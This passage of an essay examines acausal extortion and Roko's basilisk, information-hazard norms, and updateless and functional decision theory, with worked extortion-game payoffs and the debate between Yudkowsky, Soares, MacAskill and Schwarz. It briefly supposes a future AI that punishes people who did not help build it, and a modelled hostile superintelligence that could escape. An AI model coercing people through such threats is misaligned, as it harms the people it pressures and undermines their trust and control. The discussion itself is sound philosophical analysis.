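People can choose not to know something only if they know roughly what they are avoiding. Watson knew what the gene was and what he might learn from it. In acausal extortion, the dangerous information is the idea itself, so someone who knows enough about it to decide whether to think about it may already have had the thought. Other people can protect her by not telling her about it, which is the argument for a norm against spreading such ideas.

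The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* sorts such risks into types, several of which fit acausal extortion. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to act on it. A "knowing-too-much hazard" arises when information makes the person who has it a target, as it does for the compliant victim. Another category covers information that simply makes people miserable.

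Bostrom's "attention hazard" is the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because trying to hide an idea suggests it is worth having. This had happened on LessWrong the year before.

In July 2010, a contributor called Roko published the post behind the basilisk there, about the burdens of trying to reduce risks to humanity's survival. In one passage, Roko suggested that a future AI with good intentions might have a reason to punish people who had known that such work mattered but had given less to it than they could. Like the unaware victim, people who had never taken the subject seriously had little to fear, so Roko was telling readers that reading and believing the post might put them in danger.

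Yudkowsky replied angrily that people should not think in detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the blackmail. He then deleted Roko's post and its comments, and LessWrong banned discussion of the subject for several years.

The restriction did not stop the idea from spreading. Copies of the post circulated elsewhere, and critics of LessWrong took the deletion as proof that its founder believed the argument. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By 2018 the basilisk was well known enough for a gossip column to report that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had met through a joke about it.

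In 2014, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that could get its readers tortured, immediately published it. Yudkowsky had not thought Roko's version was right, but he had worried that some variant might be, and he admitted he should have made this clear when he responded. He also said he had not expected the matter to become such a controversy.

It is hard to know how far the idea would have spread if Roko's post had stayed up, since readers might have ignored a speculative passage in a long forum post. The deletion clearly gave journalists a better story. But deleting a post publicly, after people have read it, is one of the least promising ways to apply a norm against spreading dangerous ideas. If an author follows the norm by not publishing, there is nothing for anyone to copy, and nobody else sees that the norm worked. The episode is therefore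 good evidence against suppressing ideas conspicuously, but only weak evidence about whether it helps to withhold them quietly.

### What the norm would protect people from

People who defend such a norm may have quite different harms in mind, and they need different evidence for each.

One is extortion itself. If a distant agent could extort people who understood its threat and would comply, explaining the threat to such people would expose them to harm. The norm might even protect some people who had already heard the threat. Suppose the extorter in the game cannot tell people apart and has to threaten everyone or no one. Threatening everyone is worthwhile only if more than one person in 11 both understands the threat and would comply. If the norm keeps the share below that, the extorter threatens no one, much as vaccination can protect the unvaccinated. But acausal extortion requires an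 extorter that predicts individuals very well, and such an extorter would pick out the people who would comply.

The larger problem with this argument is that nobody has shown that any version of the extortion works on humans. In 2010, Yudkowsky worried about variants that no one had yet examined. That is a reason to be careful with new ideas of this type, but it becomes a weaker one as people examine more variants and find that they fail.

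Another harm is distress, which can occur even if the argument is unsound. Roko mentioned in his post that someone at what is now MIRI had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Andrew Critch, who argued that distant agents could use short proofs about each other, wrote in 2023 that a few people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had been a mental health hazard for people they knew. These second-hand reports about a handful of people are enough to show that such distress happens, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

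The term "information hazard" covers only true information, so strictly speaking it excludes an unsound argument that causes distress. A reader frightened by a true fact may be better off not knowing it, but one frightened by a bad argument would usually benefit from hearing what is wrong with it. A ban on the whole subject removes the rebuttal along with the argument, which left people who had already read Roko's post in 2010 with fewer places to find out why they need not worry.

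People might also act on a bad argument. Someone could give away money they need, or work on a dangerous AI project because they fear what the finished AI would do to those who had not helped. This could do damage even if no extorter ever exists. Unlike distress, it could also harm people who never heard the argument. Readers can reasonably accept the risk of distress for themselves, but they have no right to accept risks on behalf of everyone an AI might affect. In principle, then, this seems to be the strongest reason not to spread such arguments, although it rests more on what people might do than on documented cases.

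This last reason applies to persuasive bad arguments in general, and nobody wants a norm against discussing all of them. To justify singling out acausal extortion, a defender of the norm has to argue that it is unusually good at frightening people into action, or that discussing it has unusually little value. The second claim resembles Yudkowsky's argument that a limited AI has no use for thoughts about distant superintelligences. That claim is plausible about most readers but false about anyone trying to design an AI that resists extortion.

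### Critch's case against the taboo

In his 2023 essay, Critch deliberately broke with the habit of treating acausal trade as dangerous. He had thought about it for years and proved theorems about when it is feasible, and had come to believe that it contains no powerful information hazards that "stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". He said he meant this to be comforting rather than dismissive.

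He starts from his point that proofs can take the place of simulations, and adds that they avoid an endless regress in which each civilisation simulates the other's simulations. His simplest illustration is a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows some norm, and write □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose the agents are known to work in such a way that they will follow the norm once they can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. The reasoning then goes as follows:

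1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, because an if-then statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone with a proof of x can turn it into a proof of "□x → x". In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combining this with how the agents work gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of "□x → x", so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the way the agents work, x follows, and everyone follows the norm.

No agent had to simulate any other, though the proof still has to start from facts about how the agents make decisions.

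Critch then argues that it makes little sense to concentrate on one trading partner, who might treat us very badly. If distant civilisations can reason about each other, there are many of them, and it is better to ask what most would accept. They could settle on shared norms as well as trades, and could refuse certain kinds of trade altogether, as countries do with an embargo. He suspects that the most widely accepted norms would be about respecting boundaries, including the boundary around a person's mind. One of his examples is that someone who lets you influence their beliefs should get true and helpful beliefs in return. On this view, the basilisk is a poor guide to the subject because fixating on it means considering only the worst imaginable partner.

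This is a good reply to anyone who worries about one particular extorter. But Critch says he skips the detailed argument that boundaries would matter so much to everyone, and a commenter under his essay raised a serious difficulty. If civilisations often lose control of the AIs they build, most of the agents in Critch's society might be AIs whose values nobody intended, and it is hard to say what norms those AIs would favour. Critch also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. His reassurance therefore applies mainly to people thinking about distant civilisations, and does not cover an AI on Earth that can send a message and carry out its threat.

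Another commenter asked whether he had consulted other researchers before publishing, and mentioned the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can release information, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to release it, even if most of the others would not. This could happen with a new idea, but the concern applies less to an essay about an idea that *Slate* had covered nine years earlier.

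The best answer to Critch is that his claim is about clear and circumspect reasoning, and most readers don't reason that way about this subject. Someone who half-follows the argument at two in the morning may come away with the threat and not the reasons to ignore it. The Copenhagen experiment gives some support to this answer. More than 60 percent of the B players initially misjudged whether information would help them, in a game they could see in full and after passing a test on the rules. They improved by playing it repeatedly and seeing what they earned. A person worrying about a distant superintelligence never gets a result to learn from. (The B players erred by looking when they should not have, so the experiment is evidence that people misjudge such situations, and not that they are too easily frightened.)

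Critch partly agrees. He attributes the distress to poor framing, particularly too much attention to worst cases, which implies that the way people present the idea can hurt those who hear it. He recommends presenting it better. This seems right for an idea as famous as the basilisk, because careless readers will come across it whatever LessWrong allows. The case for restraint is stronger for new, more detailed versions that few people have seen. Someone who thinks of one could show it privately to a few people who know the subject before deciding whether to publish. This takes little effort and leaves researchers free to look for flaws.

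A norm against spreading dangerous ideas, even if everyone followed it, would not protect a person or an AI that works out such a threat independently. Once they have thought of it, any protection has to come from how they make choices.

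## Updateless choice: knowing about a threat without being moved by it

Someone who has worked out a threat can no longer be the unaware victim in the extortion game, but she can still be the refuser, who lost nothing because she had a reputation for never paying. Updateless choice gives a general reason to refuse. If that reason is sound, people and AI systems can resist threats without staying ignorant of them.

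### Acts and policies

The usual rule of rational choice picks an act after updating on what the agent observes, while the updateless rule picks a whole policy by the prior. If x is the observation, the two rules are:

- **Act rule:** do the act a with the highest EU(a | x).
- **Policy rule:** find the policy π with the highest EU(π) by the prior, and do π(x).

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the policy rule out in full. Let M(f, E) be the probability that the world goes through the history E if the agent implements the policy f, and let U(E) be the utility of that history. Then

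EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible policy and keeps the best one, f\*. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X). The calculation doesn't depend on X, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to repeat it.

Wei Dai proposed the theory behind this rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input containing all the AI's memories and sensations and has to return an output. Its choice determines what every copy of the algorithm returns for that input, including any copy run by a predictor simulating the AI. The algorithm therefore picks the output whose consequences it prefers across all the programs it cares about, including those its input seems to rule out.

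The word "updateless" came later, as did a correction to Dai's original proposal. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the flaw with a game. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. Dai's original agent chooses its answer for heads separately from its answer for tails. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it would ask for $10 on tails, it asks for $10 on heads too. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole policy, which here means choosing both answers together, so it asks for $20 every time.

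The theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* is closely related to Dai's. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that a good predictor will have worked out the same output. Their main formula picks a single act, as Dai's first version did, but in a footnote they say they prefer to choose a policy and that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. They and Dai also differ on how to work out what else would change if the function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares use a diagram of what depends on what, while Dai, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, hopes to use something closer to ordinary conditional probabilities. Both methods give the same result in the extortion game.

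Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses what it observes, as an example from Dai shows. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on accuracy. Judged by the prior, the best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, so the AI starts with 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after a red ball. An agent that updated in the standard way would give the same answers. The two agents choose differently when something in the world depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one it is in.

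### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a case is the counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced it on LessWrong in March 2009, five months before Dai's post, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor whom the agent trusts tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads.

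Suppose the coin has landed heads. Under the act rule, the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and keeps its money. Under the policy rule, it compares two policies by the prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely:

- A policy of paying on heads is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450.
- A policy of refusing is worth nothing, because the predictor never pays out.

So the updateless agent pays the $100, even though it knows the coin landed heads and it will get nothing in return. (Dai used a prize of $10,000, which raises the value of paying to $4,950.) The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability q, paying is worth 500q − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 55 percent.

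An agent that follows the act rule would usually be glad to promise before the toss to pay, but would refuse once it saw heads. LessWrong calls this dynamic inconsistency, and compares it to setting an early alarm in the evening and switching it off in the morning. The sleeper's preferences change as the alarm gets closer, whereas the agent in the counterfactual mugging wants money just as much after the toss and refuses only because it no longer gives any weight to tails.

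An act-by-act agent might still pay if it thinks it could be a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what the real agent would do. The simulated agent would also see heads, and it would have an ordinary reason to pay, because its choice might earn the real agent $1,000. But this reason depends on the predictor's methods and on the simulated agent caring about the real one. An agent following the policy rule would pay without either assumption.

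### The two rules in the extortion game

The extortion game has the same structure. The table gives the victim's expected payoff under each rule.

| | Pay if threatened | Refuse if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Act rule, once the threat has arrived | −10 | −100 |
| Policy rule, extorter predicts perfectly | −10 | 0 |
| Policy rule, extorter wrongly threatens 1 refuser in 20 | −10 | −5 |

The victim understands the threat equally well in every row. The rows differ because the act rule treats the threat as settled, while the policy rule lets its probability depend on the policy. (Against an extorter that threatens everybody regardless, the policy rule favours paying too.)

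Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail victim who, even after receiving a threat, gives weight to the outcome in which she never received it. She regards her present reasoning as what the blackmailer predicted. If it leads her to pay, the blackmailer foresaw this and sent the letter, whereas if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer most likely never sent one. She prefers not to receive a letter, so she refuses. Her policy covers the case she is in, since it specifies separately what to do when a letter arrives. She needs no binding promise because she already does what she would have promised to do.

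Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a letter that does harm without containing any threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known for honesty and has no power over the termites finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

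An agent who picks the act that would be the best news pays when she gets the letter, because paying would mean that her house is sound. If the rumour has a 1 in 10 chance of being true, termites cost her $100,000 on average whatever her policy is. A policy of paying loses her another $900 on average, because she gets the letter and pays whenever the house is sound. She would do better if someone threw away her post unopened. Under the policy rule she refuses to pay, so she can safely read her letters.

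### Why information cannot hurt the best policy

These cases suggest that learning more never makes things worse for an agent that chooses its policy using its prior. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this when they write that their agents never assign negative value to information. A short argument supports the claim for updateless choice.

1. Describe what an agent knows by what it can tell apart. In a situation s it observes I(s), and a policy π makes it do π(I(s)).
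2. Now give it finer information, J(s), from which it can always work out what it would have observed before. In symbols, I(s) = g(J(s)) for some function g.
3. Take any policy π that was open to the less informed agent. The better informed agent can adopt the policy "work out what I would have observed, and do what π prescribes for that". It then does π(g(J(s))), which equals π(I(s)), so it behaves the same way in every situation.
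4. If outcomes depend only on how the agent would behave in each situation, the copied policy is worth exactly as much as the original.
5. The better informed agent can therefore obtain everything the less informed one could, and perhaps more. The best policy in a larger set cannot be worse than the best in a smaller one.

In the extortion game, the unaware victim cannot tell a threat from anything else, so her only policy is to carry on as usual. A victim who understands threats can choose that policy or a policy of paying. Because she can copy the unaware victim, her best policy is worth at least as much as the unaware victim's.

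The argument also applies to the two firms described earlier, where seeing its rival's output cost the follower money. If the follower could choose a policy, and the leader could predict that policy, it might decide to produce 4 units whatever it saw. The leader's best reply would be to produce 4 as well, and each firm would earn 16, as if the follower had never looked. The follower could do better still by producing 6 units whatever it saw. The leader would then produce 3, and the follower would earn 18. (What happens when the leader chooses its own policy in the same way is a much harder question.)

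Unlike Good's theorem, this argument allows other agents' behaviour to depend on the agent's own. However, it applies only to an agent that can keep to a policy after seeing the evidence. It does not apply to a victim who follows the act rule, because she will abandon the copied policy as soon as a threat arrives.

One of the two conditions in step 4 is that other agents react to the agent's policy, not to whether it has learned something. The case of the black and white boxes fails this condition, because the predictor paid more to people she expected not to look out of the window. A chooser who looks can still take the white box, as she would have without looking, but this doesn't help her if the predictor foresaw that she would look, because the box is then empty. Her best policy is not to look, and to take the $2.

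The other condition is that thinking uses no resources and leaves the agent as it was. Reading a letter nearly meets this condition. Modelling a hostile superintelligence might not, if the model could escape. Losing sleep over a threat harms a person, and no policy towards extorters can undo that harm. The condition also obscures a problem of logical uncertainty. The argument compares policies as if the agent could survey them all at once, but a real agent has to think to find the best one and decide how long to keep thinking.

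### Yudkowsky's exception

Yudkowsky defended the same conclusion in 2024, in a comment on an essay by the researcher Martín Soto. Soto had described updateless agents as scared of learning things, because other agents might exploit how they used the knowledge. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that updatelessness is what keeps information from doing harm. An updateless agent responds to a new fact as its past self would have wanted, so it has no reason to avoid the fact. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, but replied that it still has to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

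Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for an agent facing somebody who punishes it specifically for having learned something. He called such a punisher perverse, and added that the punisher must lose by its own standards when it punishes, because punishing for gain would not be perverse.

This matches the first condition of the argument above, but the word "perverse" makes the exception sound rarer than it is. A murderer who kills a witness punishes her for what she knows, and has an ordinary reason for doing so. If she had a sincere policy of never going to the police and he could see it, he would have less reason to kill her. He cannot see it, so he reacts to what he can find out, that she was there. Whenever other people can observe what someone has learned more easily than what she would do about it, ignorance can protect her better than a good policy.

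The exception therefore matters less in acausal extortion, where the extorter has to predict its victims well enough to pick out those who would comply.

### The objection that it means accepting a known loss

Academic philosophers have mostly been unconvinced by theories of this type, and their main complaint is that agents who follow them sometimes knowingly take the worse option. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A woman can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but occasionally wrong, and the woman is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz asks how that can be relevant to someone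 who has already been blackmailed and can no longer prevent it.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turns the complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that a person who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He illustrates a stark violation with an example called "Bomb". You have to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

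Functional decision theory recommends Left. Under the prior, a policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy for anyone who values survival at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But the person in the story can see the bomb and could survive by paying $100 to take Right.

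The refuser in the extortion game is in the same position, with less at stake, when an extorter threatens her by mistake.

Defenders reply that judging a choice only from inside the unlucky case ignores most of its effects. In the comments under MacAskill's critique, the decision theorist Abram Demski argues that a decision problem should come with a description of how agents get into it. In Bomb, the predictor is almost never wrong, so the description also covers all the cases in which she leaves Left empty. Demski thinks it fair to judge an agent by how it does across all the cases, weighted by the probabilities the problem gives. By that measure, the agent who takes Left does best.

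Someone at MIRI answered MacAskill with a more ordinary bet. A good predictor offers to put up two dollars against your one on the toss of a fair coin. If you lose, you can walk away without paying, but if you win, the predictor pays only if he predicted that you would have paid after losing. Taking the bet and honouring it earns you an average of 50 cents for every dollar you stake. But once you have lost, you know that paying will cost you a dollar and gain you nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you walk away. The predictor foresees this, so you never win anything. Yet few people would call it irrational to pay a lost bet, even when nobody enforces it.

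This is a good reply to anyone who finds Guaranteed Payoffs self-evident. It is less persuasive to someone looking at a bomb, and the two sides probably disagree partly about how much weight to give that person's reaction. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

One of MacAskill's objections fails. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that choosing by the prior would mean eating the avocado sandwich. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. As in the urn example, the prior supplies the weights for judging a policy, and the policy can still respond to every piece of evidence.

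Another commenter split Bomb into two problems, depending on what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, the predictor was predicting what you would do on seeing an empty box. Seeing a bomb then tells you that the predictor has made her one mistake, and the updateless policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it is not, so nobody burns. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. A purely selfish person might then take Right, reasoning that this saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is a simulation. Updateless choice cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a real problem for a theory of how humans should choose, but saw no reason to give an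 AI such values.

### Who does better

Supporters of these theories often argue that agents who follow them end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do much better than those who refuse, but refusers do better over a lifetime because they face fewer blackmailers. He prefers to compare theories across a wide range of problems without asking how the agents got into them, and admits he cannot prove this is the right test.

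Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma at hand. If a predictor rewards people for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet, that does not show that anyone should choose alphabetically. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they cannot yet define fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows their theory and punishes everybody who acts as the copy does. This seems fair because the punishment depends only on the act, yet the agent is always punished, while agents that follow other theories may not be.

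The lifetime comparison seems more relevant to resisting threats, because an extorter that predicts its victims' choices responds to whether they would refuse. The critics largely agree that it is worth being someone who would refuse. MacAskill proposes evaluating dispositions and acts separately by their effects. On his view, it can be best to be disposed to refuse blackmail even though paying is the right act once the threat has arrived, so a good character sometimes leads a person to act wrongly.

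This gives up very little in practice, but the refuser has to keep refusing while believing, correctly according to MacAskill, that paying is rational. If she is inclined to do what she concludes is rational, a good predictor will notice and expect her to give in. Someone who thinks refusing is rational has one less reason to waver.

Schwarz would avoid this problem by changing what the victim cares about while keeping her rule of choice the same. Someone proud or vengeful enough may prefer ruin to letting a blackmailer profit. In the extortion game, the act rule favours refusal if spiting the extorter is worth more than 90 to her, the difference between losing 100 and losing 10. A good predictor would then leave her alone, just as it leaves the updateless refuser alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have equipped people in roughly this way. But spite is less selective than a policy.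 The vengeful victim also refuses an extorter that makes threats no matter what anyone would do, and so loses 100 when she might have lost 10, whereas an updateless agent that recognised this extorter would pay. The vengeful victim still gets the outcome she prefers, but other people may have to bear the ruin with her.

A more technical objection, from MacAskill, is that there is no sharp line between a real prediction of an agent's choice and a mere statistical correlation with it. A predictor need not run anything like the agent's own reasoning. If Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, it might check only nationality. Functional decision theory would seem to treat this as a mere correlation, which the agent's choice does not affect. MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator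 that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none. Whether it is doing the same sums depends on what the sign means to its users.

This matters for extortion. If a blackmailer picks victims by nationality or wealth, one person's refusal does not make her less likely to receive a letter, and the policy rule gives her no reason to refuse beyond those the act rule already gives. If he studies how she herself makes decisions, her refusal does make a letter less likely, which gives her a further reason to refuse. Many real cases fall between these two, so a victim needs at least a rough idea of how much the threat depended on her policy. Demski answers that updateless choice is perfectly clear when the problem comes with a prior that settles such questions. The games in this section come with such a prior, but victims of real blackmail are not given one.

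### A general commitment

A 2026 proposal is meant to end the argument by taking it out of decision theory. Nearly everyone agrees that, given the chance, it would be good to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts well. Under the proposal, a person makes one commitment now that covers all such cases. She will do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, even in situations she has not thought of yet. The author calls this "the great commitment", and the study of what it covers "commitment theory".

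One example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a dilemma named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they get there. Once they reach the cash machine, he cannot make her pay. Someone who has made the general commitment pays anyway, even if she complains that paying is irrational, and the driver saved her life because he could tell she would.

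According to the author, the recommendations are the same as those of functional decision theory, including the one in Bomb, but the justification is different. It requires only that making the commitment was a good idea and that the person keeps it, as she might keep a promise to herself to get up early. Nobody has to claim that a choice can affect the past, or that burning to death is the rational act. The author grants that whether anyone could keep the commitment in front of a live bomb is a question about human psychology, and also doubts that this is ultimately the best way to understand the subject.

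The proposal makes it easier to see how much the two sides agree on. It is close to MacAskill's separation of dispositions from acts, but it uses one general disposition, whereas he would judge each disposition by its own effects. The proposal also inherits the problem of which past self should decide, and does not solve it. Whether a commitment would have been good depends on the probabilities one uses, and a person's probabilities last week may differ from those she had at twenty.

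A commitment can also come too late. LessWrong notes that an agent who considers only what its acts cause would agree to pay in the counterfactual mugging if asked before the predictor examined it. Once the predictor has made its copy, the agent declines, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet, because a new promise can no longer influence the copy. Similarly, suppose a blackmail victim makes the general commitment only after the letter arrives, and the blackmailer, who knew her as someone who pays, did not foresee the change. Refusing would cost her 100 and would not have prevented the threat. Even the policy rule favours paying here, because the probability of the letter never depended on her new policy.

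## Refusing threats by fixed policy, and whether threateners are deterred

Someone who rejects updateless choice can still adopt a firm rule against complying with any threat, and otherwise choose each act for its consequences. This policy should suit a critic like MacAskill, who agrees that it can be best to be disposed to refuse. But anyone adopting it has to do so early, since a commitment made after a threat arrives is too late to prevent that threat.

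### Binding oneself first

In his essay on bargaining, Schelling explains how people can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept.

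The bet works only if the buyer makes it first. If the seller has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000, neither can give way and there is no sale. The seller must also know about the bet, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. And the bet must be hard to undo, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, though the buyer can make this more expensive by betting with many people at once.

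Possible victims of threats can use the same method. Their best defence is to do what a threat would be meant to prevent before anyone can make the threat, and the next best is to commit themselves to doing it. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, which leave a robber little reason to threaten the driver. Before speaking to a driver, police officers write the car's number on a numbered ticket that they can't erase.

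These devices work even on people who choose by the act rule. A time lock removes the option of complying, and a penalty makes complying the worse option. In the extortion game, a penalty of more than 90 for paying has the same effect as the vengeful victim's spite.

An updateless agent needs no lock or bet to refuse a threat, even one it had never considered. Precommitment covers only the threats that someone foresaw, but outsiders can check it more easily. For example, a robber can read the sign on a truck, but would find it much harder to learn which decision theory the driver follows.

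A refusal policy is also less selective than updateless choice because, like spite, it applies even to an extorter that threatens everybody whether or not they would pay. Someone could make an exception for such extorters, but then every extorter would want to look like one. Schelling observes that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle than on a number. A union that insists on $2.07½ an hour invites the question of why it wouldn't take $2.02¼, and its demand is more convincing if the figure follows from a principle such as profit sharing. "Never pay" is a principle of this kind, and it leaves far less room for argument than "pay if the extorter seems impossible to deter."

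### Telling threats from offers

A policy of refusing threats needs a way to distinguish them from other unwelcome conditions. A landlord who says "pay the rent or leave" is not making a threat, so a tenant who refuses on principle will lose her flat.

Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's incentives. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if a rival does may only be warning the rival of what he would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would have no incentive to strike, either before or after the employer decides. This distinction is close to the definition used so far, which depends on the threatener's motive.

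Applying that definition requires looking at why the harm was planned, and not only at the incentives of the person who would carry it out. A threatener can delegate the threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the costs. The agent then has an ordinary incentive to do harm, but someone created that incentive to put pressure on the victim. A racketeer who burns down one shop also gains from the fire if it frightens the other shopkeepers on the street. In both cases, nobody would have planned the harm if it could not change what anyone did, so both count as threats.

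Under a second definition, a person faces a threat if she ends up worse off than she would have been if the other party had never considered her, regardless of that party's motives. An ordinary offer is not a threat under this definition, because she can decline it and be no worse off.

The two definitions disagree about a thief who notices a bicycle that is worth $200 to its owner and $40 to him. He tells her that he will take it unless she gives him $50. He wants the bicycle and would take it even if she could not respond, so he makes no threat under the first definition. Under the second he does, because she would have been better off if he had never noticed her. Refusing on principle would cost her $200 instead of $50 and would not put him off, so the first definition gives her better advice here. (This assumes that paying doesn't attract other thieves who would not have bothered for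 the bicycle alone.)

The two definitions disagree in the other direction about a man who pulls a drowning stranger into his boat, then threatens to push him back in unless he hands over his watch. Under the first definition this is a threat, because the man would push him only to get the watch. Under the second it is not, because the stranger would have drowned without the man. Whether the stranger should be someone who refuses depends on why the man rescued him. If the man would have rescued anybody, a known refuser is saved and keeps his watch. If he came only for the watch and is good at predicting who will refuse, a known refuser drowns, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver leaves behind anyone he expects not to pay.

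A better test is whether she would have been better off if the other party had expected her to refuse. It gives sensible answers about the landlord, the thief and the man in the boat. But applying it takes much the same calculation as an updateless agent does, which a simple rule against threats was supposed to make unnecessary. A refusal policy probably has to cover the clear cases and leave the rest to judgement.

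### When refusing costs less than paying

Even in the clear cases, refusing is a good policy only if it deters enough extorters. The extortion game can show how many is enough. Suppose each victim meets one extorter, who carries out any threat the victim refuses. A share q of extorters make threats regardless of what they predict. The rest threaten only those they expect to pay, but they misjudge people at a rate e, so they sometimes threaten a refuser and sometimes spare a payer.

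A refuser then faces a threat from the indiscriminate extorters and from those who misjudge her. A payer faces one from the indiscriminate extorters and from those who judge her correctly. Their average losses are:

- **Refusing:** 100(q + (1 − q)e)
- **Paying:** 10(q + (1 − q)(1 − e))

With an error rate of 5 percent, the losses are as follows.

| Share of extorters who threaten regardless | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss |
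|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 9.50 |
| 2% | 6.90 | 9.51 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 9.53 |
| 10% | 14.50 | 9.55 |

Refusing is clearly better than paying when 2 percent of extorters are indiscriminate and slightly worse when 5 percent are. Refusing and paying cost the same when q = (1 − 11e)/(10 − 11e), which is about 4.8 percent here. If extorters misjudge more than one victim in 11, paying is better even when no extorters are indiscriminate.

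The payoffs and the error rate are only illustrative, but in general the refuser's result depends heavily on whether there are even a few extorters who cannot be deterred. The payer's loss hardly changes down the table, because nearly every extorter threatens her anyway, while the refuser loses 100 each time an extorter threatens her and carries out the threat. She does better if some extorters are bluffing. If they carried out only half of the threats that victims refused, her loss at 5 percent would fall from 9.75 to about 4.9, and refusing would be clearly better than paying.

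(An extorter might also deliberately join the indiscriminate group, by committing itself to make threats before it learns what its victims have committed to.)

The same calculation can be used to compare ignorance with informed policies. If every extorter spares a victim who cannot understand threats, she loses nothing to them but gives up the value of the information she lacks. With 2 percent of extorters indiscriminate, ignorance beats refusing only if that information is worth less than 6.9 to her. With 5 percent, the best informed policy is to pay, and ignorance beats paying only if the information is worth less than about 9.5.

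That comparison favours ignorance too much, because an extorter that threatens people regardless of its predictions has no obvious reason to spare the ignorant. If those 2 percent threaten her too and carry out the harm, she loses 2 on average, and ignorance is better only if the information is worth less than 4.9. If the other extorters also mistake her for a payer as often as they mistake a refuser for one, she loses the full 6.9 and gains nothing by giving up the information. Ignorance is therefore better than refusal only where extorters can recognise ignorance more reliably than resolve, or where their threats cannot reach the ignorant. Acausal extortion may be such a case, because the threat can reach the victim only through her own thinking.

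### Refusing just often enough

An agent can deter extorters without refusing every time. Yudkowsky describes a rule for doing this in the 2022 work of fiction where he listed principles for a limited AI. In the story, children learn how to respond to unfair offers when dividing a prize.

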